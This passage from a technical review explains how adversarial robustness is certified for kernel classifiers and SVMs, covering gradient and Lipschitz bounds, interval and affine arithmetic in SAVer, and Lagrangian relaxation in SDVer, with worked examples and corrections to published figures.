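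In the two-centre example, the theorem gives 1.13 again, because a ball of that radius already contains the steepest point. The local version helps when the steepest point is far away. If we add a second pair of centres at 100 and 103, with coefficients of 10 and −10, the scores near 0 barely change and the robust radius at x = 0 is still 1.5. But the RKHS norm rises tenfold to 14.2, which cuts the certificate based on it from 0.54 to 0.05. The steepest slope anywhere also rises tenfold, which cuts the global gradient certificate from 1.13 to 0.11, while the local certificate stays at 1.13.

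Hein and Andriushchenko expect this situation to be common. They argue that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions determine the global Lipschitz constant, but most inputs lie in flatter regions.

They measured the difference on neural networks with one hidden layer, but not on kernel classifiers. On handwritten digits, the average ratio of the global certificate to the local one ranged from 0.69 without regularisation to 0.21 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty described below. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.13, so local certificates were up to eight times larger. Both certificates used upper bounds on the gradient, so these ratios also depend on how loose each bound was. The global bound was the product of bounds for the two layers, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026)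 calls such products typically "overly pessimistic".

### Bounding the gradient pair by pair

The theorem requires the largest gradient in a ball, and finding it is a hard optimisation problem in many dimensions. A search can miss the steepest point, in which case it underestimates G_j and makes the certificate unsound.

For the Gaussian kernel and L2 perturbations, Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound that a program can compute directly. Let βᵣ be the difference between the coefficients that classes j and c give to training input xᵣ. The squared gradient difference at y is then a sum over all pairs of training inputs:

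4γ² × sum over r, s of βᵣβₛ · (y − xᵣ)·(y − xₛ) · exp(−γ‖y − xᵣ‖²) · exp(−γ‖y − xₛ‖²)

The method bounds the term for each pair separately over the ball. It uses an upper bound on the rest of the term if βᵣβₛ is positive and a lower bound if it is negative. Each bound combines the extreme values of the inner product and of the exponentials, both of which have simple formulas.

The bound is sound but not tight, partly because the extremes within a pair may occur at different inputs. In the two-centre example, the centre at 0 paired with itself contributes y²·exp(−2y²). The bound replaces y² with R² and the exponential with 1, although y² equals R² only at the edge of the ball and the exponential equals 1 only at its centre. This reduces the certified radius from 1.13 to 0.70.

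The bound misses much of the cancellation between positive and negative terms from different pairs. Suppose two training inputs almost coincide and have coefficients of 10 and −9. Together they act like one input with a coefficient of 1. If the rest of each term varies between 0.9 and 1.1 over the ball, the true sum is at most about 1.1, but the pairwise bound is (100 + 81) × 1.1 − 180 × 0.9 = 37.1. The gradient bound is the square root of this, so it is almost six times too large, and the certified radius is almost six times too small. The problem can be severe for a digit classifier, which has thousands of overlapping training inputs.

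A simpler bound multiplies each kernel's steepest slope over the ball by the absolute value of its coefficient, then adds the results. It certifies a radius of 1.06 in the two-centre example, which is better than the pairwise bound, and needs one term per training input instead of one per pair. But it ignores cancellation, so for the coefficients 10 and −9 it is about three times looser than the pairwise bound. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger radius.

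The pairwise sum is also slow to compute. With 60,000 training inputs, it runs over 3.6 billion ordered pairs, and it changes with the test image, the rival class and R.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation and the digit experiment

The theorem also suggests what to penalise in training. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average of

‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖₂²

over all training inputs xᵢ and all pairs of classes l and m. For a linear classifier, this is the average squared L2 distance between the classes' weight vectors, which are the denominators in the exact L2 certificate. For a kernel classifier the penalty is convex in the coefficients, so with a convex loss, training is still a convex problem. Adding the same function to every class's score changes neither the penalty nor the decisions. The penalty has one important limitation, though: it covers gradients only at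 the training inputs, while the certificate depends on gradients throughout a ball around each test input.

They tested it on MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. All three classifiers used a Gaussian kernel and the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass form of the logistic regression loss. The paper calls the classifier with the standard RKHS-norm penalty an SVM, but this loss makes it kernel logistic regression. The researchers set the kernel width relative to the average distance between a training image and its 40 nearest neighbours, and chose the width and penalty strength that gave the lowest test error. They calculated certificates only for these settings because the certificates took so much computation.

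To compute the attack distances, they replaced the scores with a linear approximation at the image and solved for the smallest L2 perturbation that achieved a target score difference while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the target by binary search until the perturbed image reached the real decision boundary.

| Penalty | Test error | Average certified L2 radius | Average L2 attack distance | Attack distance ÷ certified radius |
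|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 0.037 | 2.39 | 65 |
| RKHS norm | 1.48% | 0.058 | 1.91 | 33 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 0.045 | 3.12 | 69 |

The average attack distance is between 33 and 69 times the average certified radius. A radius of 0.058 allows one pixel to change by 14 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 218 pixels to change by one step each, which is far less visible than the changes the attacks needed.

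The two measures also rank the classifiers differently. The RKHS-norm penalty gave the largest certified radius but the smallest attack distance, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave the largest attack distance and the second-largest certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko write in their introduction that cross-Lipschitz regularisation improves both measures, but for these kernel classifiers it does so only compared with no penalty.

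Hein and Andriushchenko found weaker guarantees than for their neural networks and attributed this to the "relatively loose bound". Looseness could also explain the different rankings. The RKHS-norm penalty tends to discourage large coefficients of opposite sign, which weaken the pairwise bound. The cross-Lipschitz penalty allows such coefficients as long as their gradients cancel at the training inputs, but the pairwise bound accounts for little of this cancellation. The certified radii are therefore poor evidence about which classifier is more robust. The attack distances are not conclusive either, since an attack based on one linear approximation may miss shorter perturbations.

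The altered images give some support to the ranking from the attacks. For one handwritten 1, the attack on the classifier with the RKHS-norm penalty changed the decision to 7 with a perturbation of 1.2. For the cross-Lipschitz classifier, the attack needed a perturbation of 3.5 and changed the decision to 8. Hein and Andriushchenko judged the second image to be on the border between a 1 and an 8, so they considered the new decision correct.

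### Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training

Cranko and colleagues constrain training so that the global L2 Lipschitz constant of the kernel classifier stays below a chosen L. The obvious method is to pick some inputs at random and require the gradient norm to be at most L at each. These constraints are convex in the coefficients, but the gradient norm may be larger between the sampled inputs. Cranko and colleagues show that keeping it below L + ε everywhere may take a number of samples that grows like 1/ε^d, where d is the number of input dimensions, which makes the method impractical for images. The space of 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners alone, or about 10²³⁶.

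They avoid this by bounding the gradient at all inputs at once. Let g_j(x) be the slope of the score when only input number j changes. For a Gaussian kernel, g_j belongs to the same space of functions as the score, so g_j(x) is the inner product of a fixed vector g_j with the image φ(x) in feature space. The squared gradient norm is therefore

sum over j of ⟨g_j, φ(x)⟩².

Every φ(x) has length 1, so replacing φ(x) with a unit vector that maximizes the sum gives an upper bound that holds for every input. This bound is the largest eigenvalue of the d × d matrix with entries ⟨g_i, g_j⟩.

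Many kernels, including the Gaussian, are products of one-dimensional kernels, one for each input coordinate. For these, Cranko and colleagues compute the off-diagonal entries exactly and estimate the diagonal ones with the Nyström approximation. It samples n values of each coordinate, centres a one-dimensional kernel on each value, and replaces the functions in the inner product with their best approximations by combinations of those kernels. The approximation can only underestimate the diagonal entries, so the guarantee must allow for error.

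The theorem states that if the approximate eigenvalue is at most L², then the true one is at most L² + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that n is at least of order

(1/ε²) × log(d/δ),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the kernel. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples, but the input dimension matters little. Going from 784 input numbers to 150,000 raises log d only from 6.7 to 11.9.

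The probability δ refers to the random choice of samples. A successful draw gives a limit that holds for all inputs, but an unlucky one may invalidate every certificate computed from it. Cranko and colleagues prove that Gaussian and periodic kernels meet the theorem's conditions. The Laplacian kernel with L1 distance is also a product kernel, but its slope jumps at each centre and so lies outside the function space. It is not known whether the "inverse" kernel 1/(2 − x·z), which is not a product kernel, meets the conditions.

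#### An exact formula for Gaussian kernels

For Gaussian kernels the sampling turns out to be unnecessary. Cranko and colleagues approximate the diagonal entries on the grounds that the inner products involved differ from the kernel's mixed second derivative, which would be easy to compute. But the two are equal for any kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs, because moving the input one way has the same effect as moving the centre the other way. With r = x_a − x_b and σ = 1/√(2γ), the matrix is exactly

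sum over a, b of α_aα_b · k(x_a, x_b) · (I/σ² − rrᵀ/σ⁴),

where I is the identity matrix. The resulting Lipschitz bound holds with certainty.

However, this bound isn't necessarily better than the RKHS norm. In the two-centre example, the matrix is the single number 4.008, so the slope limit is its square root, 2.002. This certifies a radius of 0.50, compared with 0.54 from the RKHS norm and 1.13 from the true steepest slope.

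Cranko and colleagues found their bound tighter in tests, but only against the inflated RKHS-norm limit described earlier. In high dimensions, their bound is unlikely to be much tighter than the correct limit, N/σ, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is at least the average eigenvalue, which is N²/σ² minus a correction divided by d.

#### Experiments with the constraint

The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, a neural network first turned each photograph into 512 features, and the attack changed these features instead of the pixels. The experiments set L to 100 for L2 perturbations and 1,000 for L-infinity ones. They compared the Gaussian-kernel classifier with two Parseval networks, which are neural networks whose weight matrices are restricted to keep the Lipschitz constant small. Under a 100-step attack, the kernel classifier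 was more accurate than both networks on all three datasets and in both norms.

These results are accuracies under attack, with no certified radii. With L = 100, the difference between two class scores can change by up to √2 × 100 = 141 per unit of L2 perturbation, so certifying a radius of 1 would require a score margin of 141. The experiments also replaced random sampling with a faster method, in which an optimiser searched for the input with the steepest gradient after each round of training and added it to the samples. In a test on 400 images of 0s and 1s, this brought the measured Lipschitz constant below the target of 3 with far fewer samples than random sampling. But the optimiser finds only local maxima, so the measured constant may be lower than the true one. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure, and Cranko and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

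### Adding curvature

A gradient certificate assumes the steepest slope along the whole path to the boundary. If the score is nearly flat at x, a better assumption may be that the slope starts at its actual value and grows at a limited rate. Let m be the score, g the gradient norm at x, and K a limit on how fast the score can curve downwards. After a perturbation of L2 size r, the score is at least

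m − g·r − ½K·r²,

which stays positive until r = 2m/(g + √(g² + 2Km)). In the two-centre example, g is only 0.0007 because x = 0 is almost exactly at a peak, and K is 2.004. The certified radius is 1.00, better than the pairwise bound's 0.70 but below the 1.13 from the steepest slope. Here the assumption of constant curvature is too cautious, since the real score curves downwards less and less on its way to the boundary.

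For a quadratic score, the curvature is the same everywhere and needs no bounding. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, certify a classifier of this kind. It models each class i as a Gaussian cloud of points with mean μᵢ, covariance matrix Σᵢ (which describes the cloud's shape) and frequency πᵢ, and gives it the score

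−(x − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ.

This is the long-established method of quadratic discriminant analysis. Let c be the winning class and m its lead over the runner-up. Expanding the difference between two scores gives a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term in the perturbation, and bounding the last two separately gives

certified L2 radius = m / (G + √(G² + κm)).

Here G is the largest norm of Σ_c⁻¹(x − μ_c) − Σᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) over the rivals i, and each of these norms is half the gradient norm of the corresponding score difference. The curvature κ is the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ_c⁻¹ over the rivals, or zero if none is negative. When κ is zero, the formula reduces to m/(2G), the score margin divided by the largest gradient norm.

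For example, suppose two equally common classes have one-dimensional inputs, with means 0 and 5 and variances 1 and 4. At x = 0 the first class leads by 7.64, G is 1.25 and κ is 0.75. The certified radius is 7.64/(1.25 + 2.70) = 1.93, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem would certify 1.57, because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path. In more dimensions the formula can give less than the robust radius, because the gradient may not point in the direction of greatest curvature.

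A degree-2 polynomial kernel also produces a quadratic score, so the same calculation certifies an SVM with that kernel. The score's gradient at x replaces G, and the smallest eigenvalue of the score's quadratic part replaces κ, with the appropriate factors of 2.

#### From latent space back to images

Photographs don't form Gaussian clusters, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first pass each image through a pretrained neural network encoder, fine-tuned to make its outputs closer to Gaussian. The certified radius then applies in the encoder's output space, called the latent space. To get a radius for the image itself, the latent radius must be divided by L, an upper bound on how much the encoder stretches distances near that image, as with a linear layer on fixed features.

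In the published formula, L multiplies only the square root in the denominator, but it should multiply the whole denominator. When L is above 1, the published formula can give a radius up to twice the correct one.

A larger problem is that the experiments used an estimate of L rather than a proven value. The estimate came from CLEVER, a method that samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to the largest one. If the estimate is too low, the resulting radius is too large, so the radius for the image is also only an estimate.

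On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% for perturbations of L2 size 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best figures among the earlier methods they list are 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet at size 1.0, they report 45.7%, against 67.0% for the best earlier method, which took 13 times as long per image. Their figures would be certified accuracies only if the limit on L were proved.

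They also prove that if the latent distribution differs from the fitted Gaussian model by ε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. This mismatch affects only the share of inputs that the method certifies. The radius of any single input in latent space depends on the formula for the scores and is valid even if the data are not Gaussian.

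## Verifying a support vector machine over a whole region of inputs

The RKHS norm and the gradient both lead to a certificate by limiting how fast the score can change. A verifier can also bound the score itself, by computing a number that the score can't fall below anywhere in a fixed region of inputs. If this lower bound is above zero, every input in the region is classified as positive. Repeating the calculation for larger and smaller regions gives a certified radius.

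The region is usually a box, in which each input number has its own lower and upper limit. An L-infinity ball is a box, and it stays one when pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Let s be the decision at x, either +1 or −1. A two-class classifier is robust over a box B exactly when

minimum over x′ in B of s·f(x′) > 0.

Any input in the box gives an upper limit on this minimum. Attacks work by finding such upper limits, but verification requires a lower limit.

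### The difficulty of the exact minimum

For a linear classifier, setting each input number to whichever of its limits lowers the signed score gives the minimum directly. For nonlinear kernels, the problem is usually NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

A degree-2 polynomial kernel is enough to make it so. The maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem, asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated. Give each node an input number xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let the score be

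f(x) = b + sum over linked pairs of xᵢxⱼ.

A kernel classifier can have this score, because xᵢxⱼ equals ¼(xᵢ + xⱼ)² − ¼(xᵢ − xⱼ)², and each square is the kernel (x·z)² for one training input z. The score is linear in each input number when the others are fixed, so its minimum lies at a corner of the box. Each corner assigns +1 or −1 to every node, which divides the nodes into two groups. A pair contributes −1 to the score if the division separates it and +1 otherwise. So proving that the score stays positive means proving that no division separates more than a certain number of pairs.

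A similar construction works for the Gaussian kernel. For each linked pair, place four training inputs whose coordinates i and j are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with zeros elsewhere. Give the first two a coefficient of +1 and the others −1. Their kernels add up to

4·exp(−2γ)·exp(−γ‖x‖²)·sinh(2γxᵢ)·sinh(2γxⱼ).

A training input at zero with coefficient β adds β·exp(−γ‖x‖²) to the score. Every term has the positive factor exp(−γ‖x‖²), so this factor doesn't affect the score's sign. The function sinh(2γxᵢ) increases between two values of equal size and opposite sign, so it can replace xᵢ in the earlier argument. Exact verification over a box is therefore NP-hard for Gaussian kernels too.

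Both constructions rely on coefficients of mixed sign. If all the coefficients are positive, finding the largest score means finding the peak of a sum of bumps. *Dimensionality Reduction for General KDE Mode Finding* (2023) proves that even approximating this peak is NP-hard for the box kernel, which is 1 up to a fixed distance and 0 beyond it. The proof doesn't carry over to the Gaussian kernel.

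NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a trained classifier may be easier to verify. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for degree-2 scores and L-infinity perturbations. For a given size δ, the algorithm either proves that no perturbation up to δ changes the decision or finds one of size at most gδ that does. The factor g grows like √(log n) for n input numbers. For 784 pixels, √(log n) is about 2.6, but g also includes a constant that the result does not specify. Over an L2 ball, by contrast, standard methods efficiently find the exact minimum of any quadratic score.

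### Interval arithmetic

SAVer, the verifier that Ranzato and Zanella published in 2019, uses abstract interpretation instead of looking for the exact minimum. Cousot and Cousot introduced this theory in the 1970s for proving facts about computer programs. The verifier runs a calculation once on a description of a whole set of inputs, and the result covers every output the set could produce. According to Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, aircraft makers use tools of this kind to check flight software of up to a few million lines. SAVer was the only verification method for SVMs in their review.

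The simplest description of a set of numbers is an interval. To add two intervals, add their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply them, take the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. The exponential function rises steadily, so applying it to both ends gives its exact range. These operations suffice for a polynomial or Gaussian kernel. (SAVer also rounds outwards, as described earlier, to guard against floating-point errors.)

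Interval arithmetic can give an exact bound. One example is the earlier classifier with two centres on a line, f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²), on inputs from −r to r. The first exponential is smallest at x = r and the second is largest there, so the interval bound equals the true minimum of f. Interval arithmetic therefore certifies every radius below the robust radius of 1.5, whereas the gradient bound certified 1.13 and the RKHS norm bound 0.54.

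The method gives loose bounds when different terms reach their extremes at different inputs, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, it bounds x − x between −2 and 2, although x − x is always zero. Suppose the positive centre in the example is replaced by two nearly identical training inputs with coefficients of 10 and −9. The score barely changes, but the interval bound now combines the lowest kernel value for the first input with the highest for the second, so the certified radius falls from 1.5 to 0.32.

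The toy SVM from Ranzato and Zanella, mentioned earlier, shows the problem in detail. It has two input numbers, four support vectors and the kernel (x·z)², and its score is

f(x) = 0.000536(8x₁ + 7x₂)² − 0.00378(10x₁ − 4x₂)² − 0.000923(8x₁ + x₂)² + 0.00417(9x₁ − 5x₂)² + 3.33.

The input is (5, 1), where the score is about 1.64, and the box allows each number to change by up to 1. The four squares then range over

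- 1,024 to 3,844 for 8x₁ + 7x₂
- 1,024 to 3,600 for 10x₁ − 4x₂
- 1,024 to 2,500 for 8x₁ + x₂
- 676 to 2,916 for 9x₁ − 5x₂

Each of these ranges is exact, but adding them with their weights gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74, which includes both signs and so doesn't settle the predicted class. The lower end takes the first square at (4, 0), the second at (6, 0), the third at (6, 2) and the fourth at (4, 2), and no single input can be at all four corners of the box. The true range is only about 0.9 to 2.3.

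### Affine forms

Affine arithmetic tracks which inputs the terms share. It represents each input as its central value plus a symbol for the deviation, here x₁ = 5 + ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + ε₂, where each ε lies between −1 and 1. Later quantities are constants plus multiples of the same symbols, so x₁ − x₁ is exactly zero.

Squaring produces terms that don't fit this format. For the second support vector,

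(46 + 10ε₁ − 4ε₂)² = 2,116 + 920ε₁ − 368ε₂ + (10ε₁ − 4ε₂)².

The last term lies between 0 and 196, so the method replaces it with 98 plus or minus 98. The same steps for all four squares give:

| Support vector | Weight | Affine form of the square |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 2,321.5 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ ± 112.5 |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 2,214 + 920ε₁ − 368ε₂ ± 98 |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 1,721.5 + 656ε₁ + 82ε₂ ± 40.5 |
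| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 1,698 + 720ε₁ − 400ε₂ ± 98 |

In the weighted sum, the second support vector contributes −3.48ε₁ and the fourth contributes +3.00ε₁, so these two terms mostly cancel. The ε₂ terms cancel almost completely. The score is about 1.69 − 0.68ε₁ ± 0.88, which lies between 0.13 and 3.25. The score is therefore positive over the whole box, so the decision is robust there.

Ranzato and Zanella reach the same conclusion with a printed range of 0.20 to 3.07. Their calculation sets ε₁² and ε₂² to 1, although both can take any value from 0 to 1. At the centre of the box, the second square is 46² = 2,116, but their form allows only 2,152 to 2,312. This error makes the range slightly too narrow, but the proof still holds after correction.

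Ordinary affine arithmetic adds a new symbol for every nonlinear operation, which would mean at least one per support vector. SAVer uses reduced affine forms, which collect the errors from all these operations in a single ± term. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the collected errors can only add up, while terms that share a symbol can cancel.

As a result, affine forms aren't always tighter than intervals. In another example, Ranzato and Zanella evaluate (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)² with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1. Intervals give −4 to 16. The published affine range is −6 to 14, which is wrong because the expression equals 15 at (1, −1). The calculation subtracts one error term from another when it should add them, and the correct affine range is −7 to 15. Intervals still give the tighter lower bound and affine forms the tighter upper bound, so SAVer runs both and keeps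 the overlap, here −4 to 15. These mistakes are in worked examples and don't by themselves show that the program has the same fault.

### Two classes and many classes

For a two-class linear SVM, interval arithmetic is complete as well as sound if the program first combines the support vectors into a single weight vector. Each input coordinate then appears only once in w·x + b, so the calculation never uses two different values for the same coordinate at once. If the output range includes both signs, the sign attack described earlier produces a counterexample.

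Applying interval arithmetic to the sum over support vectors without first combining its terms would make the bounds inexact. Suppose a one-dimensional SVM has the score 10x − 9x. For x between 1 and 2, the score ranges from 1 to 2, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and gives a range from 10 − 18 = −8 to 20 − 9 = 11.

The verifier is also incomplete when two-class machines vote to choose among more than two classes, as in Ranzato and Zanella's multiclass SVMs. It checks each machine over the region. If it proves that a machine picks the same class throughout, that class gets one certain vote. Otherwise, both of the machine's classes get a possible vote. These votes give each class a minimum and a maximum total, and the verifier can rule out a class only if its maximum is below another class's minimum.

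Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and a region that contains just two inputs, x and x′. Class 1 wins at both, so the decision is robust. Five of the ten machines change their vote between the two inputs, and a sixth, which decides between classes 1 and 5, does so too. Even with perfect knowledge of which votes each machine can cast, the verifier arrives at these totals:

| Class | Votes at x | Votes at x′ | Possible votes according to the verifier |
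|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |

Class 1 loses the vote against class 5 at x and the vote against class 4 at x′, but it never loses both at the same input. The ranges don't record which votes change together, so they allow class 1 to fall to two votes while class 5 rises to four. Ranzato and Zanella write that the verifier can't decide between classes 1 and 5. By their rule, however, the verifier can't rule out any of the five classes, since no class has a minimum above 2 or a maximum below 2.

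Checking each pairwise machine separately is enough when one class wins all of its pairwise comparisons throughout the region. With ten classes, that class always gets nine votes, and no other class can get more than eight. In the remaining cases, a complete check for linear machines would have to determine which combinations of votes can occur at the same input. Linear programming can test any one combination, but the 45 machines have 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion, before any are ruled out.

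Classifiers with one score per class do not combine votes, so the verifier can bound the difference between two scores directly, as it does for linear classifiers.

### What SAVer proved on images

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained SVMs with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (degrees 2, 3 and 9) on between 1,000 and 60,000 images. They then ran the verifier on the 10,000 test images, excluding those that the SVM misclassified. On MNIST, these were about 3% of the images for the Gaussian and polynomial kernels and about 7% for the linear kernel.

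The Gaussian kernel gave the highest share of proofs. In a shorter paper of the same title, Zanella (2019) reports these figures for MNIST:

| L-infinity perturbation | Correctly classified images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.06 | 82.21% |
| 0.07 | 67.76% |
| 0.08 | 48.02% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

The percentages exclude misclassified images, so certified accuracy is slightly lower, about 96% for a perturbation of 0.03. A perturbation of this size allows every pixel to change by up to seven of the 255 brightness steps.

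SAVer's guarantees are much stronger than those Hein and Andriushchenko obtained from gradients. Their best average certified L2 radius for a Gaussian-kernel classifier on MNIST was 0.058. SAVer proved robustness for 82% of the correctly classified images over a box of size 0.06, which contains the entire L2 ball of radius 0.06 as well as perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.68. Some of the improvement may come from the classifiers, which the two groups trained differently.

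The proofs took about 0.42 seconds per image at every perturbation size. Intervals alone take only a few milliseconds but prove far less. With reduced affine forms, the time grows linearly with the number of support vectors and slightly faster than linearly with the number of pixels.

The verifier proved robustness for a smaller share of inputs when SVMs were trained on more images. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that overfitting on the larger training sets made the classifiers more sensitive. But looser bounds could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. More training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds to the error term that can't cancel.

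They also ran the verifier on the misclassified images, to see how often it could prove that the SVM gives the same wrong answer throughout the box. It succeeded much less often than on the correctly classified images, as one would expect if most mistakes occur close to a decision boundary.

Boxes can describe large changes to some pixels as well as small changes to every pixel. In one test, the adversary could set the pixels in a frame along the image's border to any value but could not change the rest. A frame two pixels wide covers 208 of the 784 pixels. The SVMs were far more robust to these changes on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, because the edges of digit images are almost entirely blank, while clothes often reach the border.

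### The comparison with neural networks

Ranzato and Zanella compared their results with those of DeepPoly, a neural network verifier that also uses abstract interpretation. They used the first 100 MNIST test images and read DeepPoly's percentages from published charts, so these are approximate. The comparison included two networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

| L-infinity perturbation | SVM, Gaussian | SVM, degree-9 polynomial | Network, adversarial training | Network, ordinary training |
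|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The sample is small. A share of 96.7% isn't possible with 100 images, but it fits 87 out of 90, so the polynomial SVM's percentages probably exclude about ten misclassified images. If so, the verifier failed on three images at 0.03.

Ranzato and Zanella conclude that SVMs "can be proved more robust" than the adversarially trained network. That wording is accurate, but it doesn't establish that SVMs are more robust, because each percentage depends on the verifier as well as the model. DeepPoly proved 10% of the ordinary network's decisions stable. The other 90% may include both unstable decisions and stable ones that DeepPoly's bounds were too loose to prove. A network with several layers is harder to bound than an SVM because approximation errors pass from one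 layer to the next. Adversarial training may have made the other network more robust, easier to verify, or both.

The comparison includes no attacks on the unproved images, so it doesn't show how many of them are really vulnerable. In the shorter paper, Zanella accepts that a strict comparison isn't possible, but calls SAVer at least competitive in provable robustness and clearly faster than DeepPoly. Attacks give better evidence about the models themselves. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly under attack than ordinarily trained networks.

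### Lagrangian relaxation

SAVer's bounds are still loose for nonlinear kernels. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023; journal version February 2024) introduced a second verifier, SDVer, to improve them. SDVer uses the fact that a kernel SVM has the structure of a shallow neural network. The first layer computes one number per support vector, either its inner product with the input (linear and polynomial kernels) or its squared distance from the input (Gaussian kernel). A fixed function turns each number into a kernel value, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these values. With the sigmoid kernel, tanh(a·x·z + c), the SVM is an ordinary network with one hidden layer, and exact verification is NP-hard in that case, according to the paper.

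Let zᵢ be the number that the first layer computes for support vector xᵢ. For a Gaussian kernel and a positive decision, the task is to minimise

b + sum over i of αᵢexp(−γzᵢ)

over the inputs x in the box, with zᵢ = ‖x − xᵢ‖² for every i. These equations make the problem hard, because they tie all the zᵢ to the same input. Lagrangian relaxation drops the equations and adds a term λᵢ(‖x − xᵢ‖² − zᵢ) for each one. The multiplier λᵢ is a number of either sign that the verifier is free to choose. Each zᵢ can now vary within its own range regardless of x, but any disagreement between them changes the total.

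For fixed multipliers, the minimum of this new total is called the dual value. It is easy to compute because the minimization splits into one-variable problems, one for each zᵢ and one for each pixel.

Every dual value is a lower bound on the true minimum. At a real input the equations hold, so the added terms are zero and the total equals the score. The relaxed problem includes every real input along with many impossible combinations, so its minimum can't be higher than the lowest real score. Any dual value above zero therefore proves robustness, even if the multipliers aren't optimal.

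The example with coefficients of 10 and −9 shows the effect. Take the inputs from −0.9 to 0.9. Both z₁ and z₂ equal x², which lies between 0 and 0.81. With multipliers of −μ and μ for these two and zero for the third centre, the x² terms cancel and the dual value is

min(10exp(−z₁) + μz₁) + min(−9exp(−z₂) − μz₂) − exp(−4.41),

where each minimum runs over the range from 0 to 0.81.

| μ | Dual value |
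|---|---|
| 0 | −4.56 |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0.05 |
| 7 | −0.19 |

With μ = 0, z₁ and z₂ vary independently, and the result is the interval bound. All four dual values are valid lower bounds on the true minimum of 0.43, but only the one at μ = 6 is positive. It proves robustness within a radius of 0.9, almost three times the 0.32 that intervals certify.

Even the best multipliers can leave a gap between the dual bound and the true minimum. At radius 1, the true minimum is 0.35, but the best dual value is about −0.12. Splitting the box into smaller boxes and bounding each one can settle such cases, and some verifiers for Gaussian processes do this.

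The SDVer experiments used two-class tasks, which need no voting, with 100 images per task. SDVer and SAVer gave equal results for linear kernels, as theory predicts, because intervals are already complete there. For Gaussian kernels, SDVer proved more images robust than SAVer did. This comparison is more informative about the verifiers than the one with DeepPoly, because both methods were applied to SVMs on the same tasks.

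The drawback of SDVer is that it takes more computation, because it must calculate a dual value for each set of multipliers it tries, whereas SAVer makes a single pass through the support vectors. Since both methods are sound, one could run SAVer first and use SDVer only on the images that SAVer leaves undecided.

### Later tools

More recent work also treats SVMs as networks, but does so to use existing software. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISAR, which translates an SVM with a linear, polynomial or Gaussian kernel, including its pairwise votes, into the graph format that neural network verifiers read. A user can then check the same property with several verifiers, or check properties other than robustness.

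In the published test on SVMs, Alberti and colleagues checked only ten inputs to a linear MNIST classifier from SAVer's developers, using both SAVer and a network verifier called PyRAT. Both tools proved the same eight inputs robust and did not prove the other two. SAVer took about 45 milliseconds per input and PyRAT about 20 seconds. The test shows that the translation works on these inputs, but it doesn't show how tight a general network verifier would be on a Gaussian kernel, which is the harder case. Alberti and colleagues still see a reason to prefer a general platform, since SAVer no longer appears to be under active development.

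Running several verifiers can also expose faults in the verifiers themselves. In a separate test on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Alberti and colleagues found that the Python version of one tool reported a counterexample to a property that the original version had proved.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025), a later paper by SAVer's developers, presents a sound and complete verification method for classifiers that give an input the most common label among its nearest training examples. Like a Gaussian-kernel SVM, such a classifier compares the input with stored examples, but it counts labels instead of adding up weighted similarities, so the method doesn't apply directly to SVMs.

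## Guarantees for Gaussian process classifiers

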